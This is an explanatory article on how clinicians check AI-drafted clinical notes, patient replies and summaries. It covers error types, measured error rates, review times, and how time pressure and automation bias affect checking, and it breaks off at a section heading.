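# Productivity pressure, staffing and the human review of AI-generated clinical output

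## The drafts clinicians sign and what checking them means

Hospitals and clinics increasingly use artificial intelligence to draft clinical documents, which a clinician then checks before they take effect. The best-known tool is the AI scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from it. Vendors also call it ambient documentation or ambient voice technology. The arrangement depends on the clinician's check, but patient schedules, pay contracts and staffing levels already leave clinicians little time for it.

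KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* describes an ordinary case, Jeannine Urban's check-up in November 2025 at a practice in Media, Pennsylvania. An AI scribe took the notes, and at the end of the 30-minute visit her doctor showed her a draft with sections for her history, the examination, and the plan for her rheumatoid arthritis and hot flashes. Urban found it very thorough. Doctors usually review such a draft later and sign it.

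In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes. In one consultation, the clinician proposes a thumb spica, a rigid splint, then immediately decides on a wrist brace instead. One scribe's draft read "Thumb spica applied". A clinician signing that draft at the end of a clinic, after seeing several other patients, would have to remember the change to notice the error, because the sentence is fluent and medically reasonable.

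A draft here means any AI-generated clinical text or finding that a clinician must approve before it takes effect. Examples include visit notes, replies to the messages patients send through online portals, reports on X-rays and scans, and summaries of a patient's chart or hospital stay. Drafts can put patients at risk. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found a risk of severe harm in 7.1% of AI replies to patient messages and a risk of death in 0.6%.

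Clinicians also have different sources to check each kind of draft against. A radiologist can compare a draft report with the image, and a ward doctor can compare a discharge summary with the chart. A clinician checking a visit note has to rely on memory of the conversation unless the product keeps a recording or transcript.

Scribes have spread quickly. Anderson and colleagues cite an early 2024 count in which nearly a third of US medical groups reported adopting one, and they say over 90 products are available. Experts consulted by KFF Health News estimated that a third of individual providers had access by early 2026. Kaiser Permanente alone offers a scribe to more than 25,000 doctors, advanced practice providers and pharmacists. Providers with access do not necessarily use one, however. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) summarises a study of 8,581 clinicians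 at five US academic medical centres, of whom 1,809, about one in five, had adopted a scribe. The share in late 2026 is probably higher, though this is inferred from a plan by Epic, the leading US vendor of electronic health records, to release its own scribe widely early in the year.

### Sign-off and verification

Sign-off means approving a draft. It shows that a clinician accepted the text, but not how closely they read it. Verification means comparing the draft with its source (the conversation, chart or image) closely enough to find errors and omissions. Correction means editing the draft to fix any problems found during verification. Review time is the number of minutes a clinician spends on verification and correction, which may differ from the time a proper check requires.

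Edits and a signature don't show that a clinician has verified a draft. In the wrist example, the clinician shortens the history, deletes a repeated sentence and signs, but the note still records a splint that nobody applied. A colleague checks her own draft against the transcript line by line, finds that the two agree and signs it unchanged, so her note is well verified even though it has no edits.

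A hospital cannot tell these two clinicians apart using the figures it can collect most easily. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who tried an AI scribe in July and August 2024. The vendor supplied word-level editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed. The acceptance rate is the inverse measure, the share of AI-generated text that stays unchanged in the signed document.

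A physician near the 1.9% end may be careless or may be getting good drafts. The second explanation is quite possible, because the same physicians gave 68% of 356 drafts a perfect score when rating them for safety problems. By their ratings, drafts free of safety problems were considerably more common than unedited ones, perhaps because people also edit for style. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports a similar-looking figure from a trial in a single medical group, where 21.1% of 494 notes went into the record without edits. That figure comes from the providers' own reports of how much editing each note required, whereas the vendor's log at Davis showed only that a draft had not been changed.

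Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, even when the output is wrong. A related problem is sustaining attention. "Humans stink at maintaining vigilance over time," Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told KFF Health News.

Pay can also discourage physicians from spending time on review. The US measures physician output in work relative value units (wRVUs). Each billed service carries a set number of units, and many contracts use the total to calculate pay. A physician on such a contract earns more by billing more services or higher-valued ones, and reviewing drafts takes time away from that work.

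### Four kinds of error

Kuhn describes three stages in producing a draft. Microphones capture the sound, and speech recognition converts it into a transcript and labels who is speaking. A language model then generates the note from the transcript by predicting likely text, under instructions about format. Each stage has only the output of the one before it, so later stages cannot recover a finding that the microphone missed. Some early mistakes do not reach the note, however. Anderson and colleagues counted an average of 13.9 errors per transcript, about a fifth of which carried over.

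Fabrication adds something to the note that nobody said or did. Two of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues tested recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. In one of those calls, the clinician had said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. Another draft, made from a recording in which the patient's name was inaudible, called the patient Gemzar, a brand of chemotherapy drug. That error is easy to spot, but a worse one came from a consultation about chest pain. The patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the draft recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a later doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

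In a wrong attribution, the draft records what was said but assigns it to the wrong person. At Davis, a physician found that a patient's note listed an anxiety drug belonging to the patient's spouse. As Kuhn points out, a draft can also turn a clinician's question into something the patient reported, and the sentence will still read naturally.

Changed meaning covers drafts that have the right subject but make the wrong claim about it. In one of the consultations that Fox and colleagues used, the clinician advised up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the draft gave half that dose. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, gave the simpler example of "do" and "don't", which sound much alike. The only error that Anderson and colleagues rated as carrying a risk of death was also of this kind.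 The clinician had planned immediate admission and a named antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia and sepsis, but the draft listed admission as something to consider and antibiotics only once tests confirmed infection. The thumb spica is closest to this group, but Fox and colleagues could not fit it into any published category because the clinician did say the words and then withdrew them.

An omission is something the note should contain but doesn't. One Davis physician gave the highest harm rating to a draft that left out a CT scan the clinician had discussed. In Anderson and colleagues' simulated visits, two of five platforms left out an aspirin allergy that a pregnant patient had reported.

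Omissions are also the hardest errors to find. A reader can notice a wrong dose or a strange name, but nothing on the page points to an omission. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) explain that a clinician can catch an addition by recognizing it but must recall the visit to catch an omission, which gets harder after seeing several more patients. Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher at Columbia University, added in The Hospitalist that the text around a gap still reads coherently. A transcript helps only partly, because it captures only what was said. If the clinician noticed a swollen joint but didn't mention it, the transcript will lack it too.

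This is an argument from how memory works, and a good one, but Biro and colleagues did not test it, and Fox and colleagues note that their own study does not measure what a signing clinician catches. (Experiments on missed errors exist and belong with the effects of time pressure.)

People can also disagree about whether something counts as an omission. Fox and colleagues had AI reviewers try to refute every suspected error. Of the suspected wrong doses and measurements, 32.2% survived, compared with 6.1% of the suspected omissions. Whether a note needed to mention a symptom is a matter of judgement, unlike whether a dose is correct. In a quarter of the rejected omissions that the team re-examined, the supposedly missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

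### How often drafts contain errors

Four studies offer rates for visit notes.

| Study | Material | What counted as an error | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 44 drafts from 2 products; actors' scripts based on 11 real visits | Omission, addition, wrong output, irrelevant or misplaced text | The medical residents who had read the physician's part | 70% of drafts with at least one error; 2.9 errors per draft |
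| Anderson and colleagues | 14 simulated visits, 5 platforms | A key element from an expert checklist missing, wrong or partly correct | Graders using the checklist | 26.3% of key elements |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 drafts from real visits, 1 product | Omission, hallucination, misplaced or misattributed content, bias | The physician who had held the visit | Omissions in 18% of drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%; an error with serious potential harm in 5.3% |
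| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes from 142 consultations, 3 products | A failure that survived AI reviewers with orders to refute it | AI models, with two clinicians checking samples | 31.3% of notes with at least one failure |

Biro and colleagues counted drafts with any error, while Anderson and colleagues counted missing or wrong elements within drafts, so the figures do not show that scribes improved from 70% to 31%. A draft with a quarter of its key elements missing or wrong almost certainly contains at least one error, so by the first measure the second study's error rate would probably be close to 100%. One free tool that got 46.1% of elements wrong also raised the 26.3% figure. The four commercial platforms ranged from 16.7% to 23.3%, with an average of about 21%.

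*The Third Listener*, a blog essay (SmarterArticles, 2026), relays press reports of findings by Ontario's Auditor General on the 20 AI scribes that the province had approved. In tests, nine reportedly fabricated information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and 17 missed important details about patients' mental health. If the reports are accurate, the faults are widespread across products, but a count of products doesn't show how often a given note contains one.

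Who judges the drafts matters as much as the unit. Taylor and colleagues used real visits, which is a great advantage, but their physicians were volunteers who rated their own drafts a median of 3.9 hours afterwards. A physician who has forgotten a detail cannot report that it is missing, so I expect the 18% figure for omissions is too low.

 Checklists and transcripts do not have that weakness.

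Fox and colleagues tested how much the measured error rate depends on the review standard alone. They had the same AI model twice review 1,295 suspected errors from 115 of their notes. The strict instruction was to refute a suspected error if refuting it was at all defensible, and the model upheld 9.3%. The lenient instruction was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, and the model upheld 79.0%. The share of notes with at least one upheld error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The lenient instruction is closer to what a clinician is supposed to do before signing, and by that standard nearly every draft needed some correction.

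The strict standard seems to exclude some real errors. Two clinicians, working separately on samples, upheld 32 of 33 confirmed failures. They also saw 13 errors that the AI reviewers had rated important and then thrown out, and judged all 13 genuine. But the test may have inflated the failure rate, because the scribes had no patient record to draw on. Without invented identities and dates, which a record might have prevented, the headline rate falls from 31.3% to 24.8%. The paper is a preprint, and its authors build evaluation tools commercially. It is the only one of the four that tested products from the summer of 2026; Taylor and colleagues collected their drafts in 2024, and Anderson and colleagues finished testing in February 2025.

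None of these rates shows whether a clinician would have written a better note. Ashok Reddy of the Veterans Affairs Puget Sound Health Care System and colleagues tested this in a study published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. According to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), they gave recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters, who did not know who or what had written each note, then scored the notes on ten qualities. The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was widest in a case of acute back pain, where the clinicians' notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI scribes' notes scored 20.3. Some of the recordings were deliberately difficult. NEJM Clinician lists two with accented speech, one with background noise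 and one in which patient and clinician wore masks. The clinicians were also writing from recordings rather than during a real clinic, where their notes might well have been worse.

In smaller comparisons, by contrast, AI notes scored higher. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from the same outpatient appointments, and the AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 against 34.6 for the clinicians' notes. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised, but slightly less accurate. Such scores deserve some suspicion whichever side they favour. Most come from versions of one rating scale, the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, and Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which two ratings of the same note barely correlated (0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Averaging over several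 raters, as Reddy's team did, reduces that problem but doesn't remove it.

All of these error rates and scores describe drafts before a clinician has corrected them. Taylor Anderson, who led the five-platform study, was slightly too sweeping in telling The Hospitalist that research had yet to examine "the postediting note that would actually go into the chart". *Validating Digital Scribes*, a review of how researchers evaluate these tools, found three studies that included manually edited drafts, although none of the studies it covered used an established, published validation framework.

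## How long a proper check takes

The quickest way to check a visit note is to read the draft on its own, which is enough to notice a chemotherapy drug's name where the patient's should be. A clinician can also read the draft against memory, asking whether each statement matches the visit and whether anything is missing. This will catch a splint that was recorded but never applied, if the clinician still remembers changing the plan. Strictly speaking, only the third method, reading the draft against the transcript or recording, is verification. It takes longest because the clinician has to go through the source as well, but it doesn't depend on memory.

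A clinician with 20 visits in a day would need about 133 minutes to read every AI draft and its transcript, or six minutes and 40 seconds a visit. This example assumes that each draft is 400 words long, that each visit contains eight minutes of speech at 150 words a minute, and that the clinician reads at 240 words a minute. The drafts come to 8,000 words and take about 33 minutes to read, and the transcripts add 24,000 words and another 100 minutes. Checking the drafts against memory alone would take somewhat more than 33 minutes, depending on how much the clinician has to stop and think.

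The reading speed is close to the 238 words a minute that Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026) took as typical for adults in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*. The notes and conversations may be shorter than the example assumes. The median draft in their Melbourne hospital study had 168 words. The average recording lasted 5.9 minutes in a US emergency network described by Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*. The right-hand column below uses those two figures and keeps the other assumptions.

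| What the clinician goes through | Minutes for 20 visits, main example | Minutes for 20 visits, shorter notes and conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 33 | 14 |
| Draft and transcript | 133 | 88 |
| Draft and recording, played at normal speed | 193 | 132 |

These times allow for one reading of each text. Going back and forth to compare them takes longer, as does correcting mistakes. A clinician could save some minutes by searching the transcript for doses and allergies instead of reading it all. That works well for checking statements already in the draft, but to find an omission, the clinician has to guess what to search for.

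AI saves much less time than a full check takes. The measured net saving from AI scribes is about 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours, or 48 seconds a visit if those hours hold 20 visits. A clinician can read about 190 words of a 1,200-word transcript in that time. The saving already accounts for whatever review clinicians do now, so only the part of the 133 minutes that they don't already spend should be counted against it. If they already read every draft once, reading the transcripts too would add 100 minutes, about six times the saving. A full check would add no time if they already read the transcripts as well, but the short editing times that some clinics report make that unlikely.

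### Measured editing times

Few researchers have timed the review itself. O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, reviewed 57 studies of AI documentation and found that few measured editing burden. They cite simulation research in which clinicians took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, 20 drafts would take 90 minutes. Clinicians in a simulation have no patients waiting, so they may spend longer on each draft than they would in a busy clinic.

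Two small studies in clinics found much shorter times. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, which covered 68 patients in an orthopaedic office, found that physicians took an average of 55.1 seconds to edit AI documentation and 81.2 seconds to write their own. In a primary care pilot, *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, revising the AI note took 15.2% as long as the consultation, which would be 73 seconds after an eight-minute visit. Either time is enough to read a short note once and change a few words, but not to read a transcript of the whole visit. The pilot has no usable comparison with ordinary note-writing because the researchers had to discard over 80% of the control recordings.

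Kashiouris and colleagues had far more data, from 14 emergency departments of the Inova health system in Virginia. Clinicians used the scribe for only some patients, so the researchers could compare each clinician's AI-assisted and conventional notes. Among 164 clinicians, the median editing time was 19.2 minutes for AI-assisted notes and 18.4 minutes for conventional ones. The median difference within a clinician was ten seconds, with a confidence interval from one minute less with AI to about a minute and a half more.

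In this comparison, clinicians spent as long revising the AI's first version of a note as they spent revising their own. The scribe may still have saved time, because in both cases the clock started only once a first version existed, which left out the typing and dictation that a scribe replaces. The 19 minutes cover the whole emergency note, including parts outside the three sections that the hospital had rearranged to suit the scribe, which may be one reason the figure is so much higher than 4.5. Clinicians chose which visits to record, and the researchers did not assess whether the finished notes were accurate.

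Akhlaghi and colleagues estimated checking time from word counts and average reading and typing speeds, rather than measuring it directly. Over four weeks in 2025, 20 doctors at St Vincent's Hospital Melbourne used an AI scribe for 248 emergency patients. The software drafted about 44,500 words, and the doctors added 18,140 and deleted 2,274. The researchers estimated about 45 seconds of reading and 95 seconds of typing per note, so correction would take about twice as long as reading.

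The modelled time saving is about 1.7 minutes per patient compared with typing the whole note. This assumes one reading of the draft and none of the transcript. At the same speeds, reading the transcript of a three-minute conversation would use up the entire saving.

In 722 of the 872 additions (83%) in the Melbourne study, the doctor added something the transcript already contained. This suggests that doctors spend much of their editing time putting back what the draft left out, though some additions may only have restored detail that a particular doctor likes to have. Doctors therefore notice some omissions, but the figures don't show what share they notice. The scribe's vendor supplied the software for the study and is listed among the authors' affiliations.

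For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, most of whom had used an AI scribe in more than 50 visits. Seventeen mentioned editing to keep the record accurate, 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary requirements, 25 mentioned detail specific to their specialty, and 26 mentioned style and readability. A neurosurgeon, for instance, makes sure the note states how many weeks of physiotherapy a patient has had, because the insurer will not approve an operation without it. The interviews don't show how long clinicians spend on each purpose, but they make it unsafe to assume that all measured editing time is spent looking for errors.

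Editing clocks can also miss verification altogether. Inova's clock excluded any stretch of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity. Reading a 400-word draft takes 100 seconds, so the clock could exclude time a clinician spent reading without touching either. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, a study of a European health system, left out 138,196 notes with no recorded edits. This was reasonable, because the researchers couldn't tell whether clinicians had used those notes unchanged, edited them later in the record or never used them. But the results therefore omit any time clinicians spent checking notes that needed no correction.

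### Replies to patients

A reply to a patient's message is usually much shorter than a visit note, and the message it answers is easy to reread, but the number of drafts makes checking difficult. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024 using audit logs, which automatically record what each user does in the health record system. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined its instructions to the AI.

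The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response. For those messages, even a glance at the draft was extra work. Overall turnaround time still fell by 6.76%, although staff needed slightly more steps in the inbox. Turnaround is the time a patient waits, and it can fall without the clinician spending any less time on the reply.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes an analysis, presented in July 2026, of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers built a tool to compare AI drafts with what clinicians write, and measured workload by how much editing the drafts needed. Many drafts were too long, failed to ask a follow-up question or included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. The researchers concluded that physicians may spend longer editing a reply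 than they would have spent writing one. They inferred this from the amount of text that needed changing and have not yet measured the time physicians spend.

Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, said that colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guessed that drafts save substantial time only when a physician has to edit less than 30% of the text, and that starting again may be quicker at 75%. If he is right, a physician has to read a draft before knowing whether it will save time. Training the AI on how individual physicians write reduced editing by 26% in the team's tests.

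The amount of text is only a rough guide to the work of checking it, as one of the Dartmouth examples shows. A 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea, and the AI's draft suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet. Her physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. The physician could not have found the problem by comparing the draft with the patient's message, because the draft did respond to what she had written. To notice it, the physician had to think about the case afresh, which is much of the work of writing a reply.

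### When the source is a long chart or other people

A patient's chart can be hundreds of times longer than the draft summary. In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, 17 clinicians with complete data spent an average of three minutes and 22 seconds per visit reviewing the chart before they had AI summaries, and three minutes and four seconds afterwards. Across the whole group, the difference was not statistically significant. A person can read about 740 words in three minutes, so the clinicians can only have checked selected points when a patient had a long history.

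Discharge from neonatal intensive care is even harder to check, because some of what a reviewer needs to know may not be in the chart. In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) used it to consider what a full check would require. They analysed 64 public Reddit threads, mostly from nursing and medical communities, and did not observe anyone using AI for a neonatal discharge. In the threads, the decision to send a baby home draws on the medical record, what nurses see at the bedside and whether the parents have learned to care for the child.

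The central argument combines two of the threads. In one, a parent described how a physician proposed removing a baby's feeding tube and nurses successfully argued for keeping it in another day. In the other, a rehabilitation clinician received an AI-generated discharge summary for an adult patient. It listed the medications started in hospital but did not explain an unusual combination of painkillers or the dose of an anticonvulsant, or mention whether the patient had had a seizure. If an AI drafted the baby's discharge summary from notes that never recorded the nurses' reasons, the doctor signing it could compare it with every page of the chart and still not know why the tube had stayed in. To find out, the doctor would have to ask the nurses, who might have gone off shift.

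Reading speed cannot predict how long a proper check takes. Atiku and colleagues call it oversight asymmetry when a reviewer has to verify a draft but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do it properly. More review time would help the doctor only if the nurses and parents were also available to answer questions.

The threads are limited evidence. Only four are central to the findings about checking AI drafts, and the point about missing reasons rests mainly on the rehabilitation clinician's thread. Some accounts are also favourable. One clinician who always read the AI summary, checked the details of consultations and added what was missing estimated that the tool at least halved the time needed. Several others valued links from each statement in a summary to the note it came from. These links should make it much quicker to check what a summary contains, but they don't help clinicians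 find facts it omits.

### Whether effort moves from writing to checking

Clinicians report that their work becomes easier with AI scribes, which suggests that the tools do more than move effort from writing to checking, as critics of AI documentation often argue. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of 2,885 health professionals. In a pooled analysis of two scribe studies that used a standard questionnaire, reported effort fell by 1.29 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.42 to 2.16). Clinicians also felt less hurried. Mental demand and documentation time fell too, but each result came from only two studies and was not statistically significant.

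*Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*, another meta-analysis, did find a significant reduction in documentation time, including time spent reviewing and editing, across 17 studies. The effect size varied greatly between studies, and a statistical test suggested that small studies with unfavourable results may be missing from the literature.

These findings suggest that clinicians are not simply replacing writing with an equal amount of checking, but they don't show how well anyone checked. Effort also falls when clinicians sign drafts without reading them closely. None of the 21 studies measured the effort of checking with a validated instrument, and Gong and colleagues conclude that it is still unknown whether AI relieves clinicians or gives them checking to do instead. Most participants were also volunteers who had adopted the tools early. Inova's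 survey illustrates both problems. Workload ratings fell by 40 points on a 100-point scale while editing time stayed the same, but only 25 of 329 clinicians responded before the scribe was introduced and 15 afterwards, all of them users of the scribe.

The argument fits imaging better than scribes, because a scribe replaces typing, whereas a radiologist using AI still has to read the scan and also has to assess the software's findings. Gong and colleagues include a German study of 91 prostate MRI cases in which reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes with AI, apparently because of the complex cases. The radiologists' workload ratings did not change significantly.

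A controlled trial at the University of Freiburg's eye hospital tested whether AI makes more work for the person who reviews the document. Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, followed 27 junior doctors through 15,615 discharge letters. As a doctor typed the letter's conclusion, the software drew on the patient's record to suggest how to finish the sentence. A senior physician then reviewed each letter and sent it back until it was fit to approve. The 11 doctors who used the AI sped up from 39.5 to 46.7 words a minute, and the others from 41.8 to 44.4. The average number of review rounds per letter fell from 1.36 to 1.26 with AI and from 1.27 to 1.23 without it, and the difference between those changes was not statistically significant.

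The juniors wrote faster without causing more rounds of review, which is evidence against the idea that spending less time on writing must mean spending more on checking. But the tool they used was quite unlike a scribe. The doctors saw one sentence at a time while composing the letter themselves, and they accepted only 31% of the suggestions on average, so much of the checking took place during the writing. They also chose whether to use the AI, and 13 of the 16 doctors in the comparison group had tried it and stopped, perhaps because it didn't suit them. Heilmeyer and colleagues counted how often a senior physician reviewed a letter but did not time the reviews, so each review could have become longer or more cursory without affecting the result.

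## What time pressure does to checking

Comparing a draft with the whole transcript takes several minutes per visit, and few clinicians have that long, so most have to skip part of the check. The usual argument is that a clinician who is short of time compares less of the draft with its source, relies on the rest without checking it, and so lets more errors into the record. The pressure may come from a full schedule, a short-staffed ward or a contract that pays by volume.

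In interviews for *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, some physicians worried that pressure for productivity would lead to blind trust in AI. One said, "I simply wouldn't check it anymore." These are predictions, and clinicians may behave differently in practice. A hurried clinician might leave clumsy sentences alone but still check every dose, or ignore the draft and type two lines instead. Relying on a draft also does no harm when the draft is right.

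### Whether hurried people look less

The evidence that people look less when they are short of time comes mostly from studies of image searches. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people search for target letters in a simulated medical task, with or without an automated aid. Participants searched less under time pressure. They also searched less when they had the aid, which suggests they followed its advice without checking it thoroughly. An aid can therefore reduce checking even without time pressure.

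*The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (2015) links speed to missed findings. Sokolovskaya and colleagues had five radiologists report CT scans at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. The radiologists missed something major in 6 of 60 scans at normal speed and in 16 of 60 at the faster speed. Five radiologists is a very small sample. They also had no AI drafts, so the study is evidence about how speed affects radiologists' own reading of scans, not how it affects their reliance on AI.

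This effect may be smaller for visit notes, because the short editing times in the two small clinic studies suggest that clinicians already skip the transcript. If so, extra pressure can only reduce how carefully they read the draft and compare it with what they remember, which is harder on a busy day anyway.

### Pathologists with a ten-second limit

The most direct test of whether time pressure makes clinicians rely on AI comes from pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. The group included 25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician member of staff, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. Pathologists routinely make this estimate because a genetic test needs a minimum share of tumour cells to work. If they overestimate the share, the test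 may give a false negative.

Each expert first judged 20 images without AI. After a two-week break, they judged the same 20 again with an AI estimate. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers used estimates from a working AI model instead of inventing them. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

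The researchers counted a judgement as right if it fell on the same side of 25% tumour cells as the true figure. That threshold is the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. If the true figure was 30%, an estimate of 40% was right and an estimate of 20% was wrong. The table also gives the average error, measured in percentage points from the true figure.

| Measure | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
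|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Reliance on the AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Judgements that went from right to wrong with the AI | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those right-to-wrong judgements | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted judgements, the expert moved their estimate across the 25% line to agree with the AI. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38, so about 7% of all AI-assisted judgements went from right to wrong. The share must be higher among cases where the expert had been right and the AI was wrong, because the 560 include many judgements in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone.

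The time limit made no difference to how often this happened, but with only 19 cases on each side, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect.

When experts made errors with the AI, the errors were larger under the time limit, averaging 27.8 points instead of 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. They didn't test the difference statistically because the groups were too small, and the errors varied so much within each group that the difference could easily be due to chance.

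Across all the images, experts were closer to the truth with the AI than without it. The time limit lowered their accuracy by 1.7 points when they worked alone and by half a point when they had the AI. The researchers suggest that the AI reduced the harm of time pressure. They may be right, but the effect was far from statistically significant (p = 0.46). The AI round also always came second, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

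### How the researchers measured reliance

The usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards a piece of advice as a fraction of the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) ÷ (advice − first judgement)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI suggests 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the AI's figure, so the weight of advice is 0.5. Ignoring the AI would give 0, and adopting its figure would give 1.

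Average reliance in the pathology experiment was 0.48 without the time limit and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). In the example, this would raise the pathologist's final answer from 29.6% to 30.8%. Such a small change may explain how reliance could grow while the number of right-to-wrong judgements stayed the same. Both answers are above the 25% line, so the extra reliance makes the error slightly larger without creating a new one.

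In their first report of the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) gave almost the same averages for reliance, 0.49 without the time limit and 0.55 with it. Reliance was higher in the 38 judgements that changed from right to wrong, at 0.58 without the limit and 0.65 with it.

These averages come from a modified formula, which divides the distance the expert moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the AI's figure. It gives the same 0.5 in the example and always stays between 0 and 1, but it ignores the direction of the move. If the pathologist had reacted against the AI and dropped from 20% to 15%, the original formula would give −0.25, a clear rejection, while the modified one would give 0.17, which looks like mild reliance.

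People rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, so an expert whose second answer varied at random would score above zero even without looking at the AI's figure. Hurried estimates probably vary more, which could explain some of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54.

Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounts for direction. Under time pressure, the weight of the AI's figure in this model rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This also suggests that experts relied more on the AI under time pressure, but the model has a related weakness. The expert and the AI were judging the same tissue, so their answers would tend to agree even if neither influenced the other. The experiment did not include a group that judged the images twice without any AI. Such a group would have shown how much of the apparent reliance, and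 how many of the 38 reversals, came from ordinary inconsistency.

The countdown also differs from the time pressure in a busy clinic. The researchers point out that pathologists feel pressed by the number of specimens waiting, rather than by a ten-second limit on each one. The participants had no clinical information about the patients, and they may have taken less care than they would at work.

### Why experts accept wrong answers

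Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong output, such as signing a note that lists half the intended dose. An omission error is missing a problem because the software didn't flag it, such as signing a note that leaves out an allergy. In a meta-analysis cited by Rosbach and colleagues, wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26%.

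Anchoring is a more general tendency that people show with or without computers. Their judgement shifts towards the first figure they see, even when they have good reason to discount it. In the pathology experiment, the experts moved towards the AI's estimate even when it was worse than their own, though they moved less in those cases. People typically move about 30% of the way towards advice they receive. In an earlier study, general practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk moved about 54% of the way.

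An AI scribe probably anchors clinicians more strongly than the pathology software did. The pathologists had formed their own view two weeks earlier, but a clinician who opens a finished note usually has no earlier version of their own to return to, and reading the draft may change what they remember.

An AI can also mislead people by agreeing with them. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), experts followed the pathology AI more closely when it matched their first, wrong estimate, and they felt more confident. The same could happen when a clinician misremembers a dose and the draft contains the same wrong figure. Contrary to what the researchers expected, time pressure weakened the effect of agreement in the study, even though it increased reliance on the AI overall.

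Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has checked. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts felt more confident with the AI than without it (3.64 versus 3.30 on a five-point scale), and the more confident they felt while using it, the more they relied on it. Experts who had been confident when working alone relied on the AI slightly less, as did those with more years in the job. This gives some reason to worry about junior doctors, though the researchers note that experience may also lead experts to ignore good advice.

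People become complacent and watch a system less closely once it has been right for a while, so reviewers are less likely to catch a bad draft after a run of good ones. As drafts improve, reviewers could therefore check them less carefully.

### Missed errors in replies to patients

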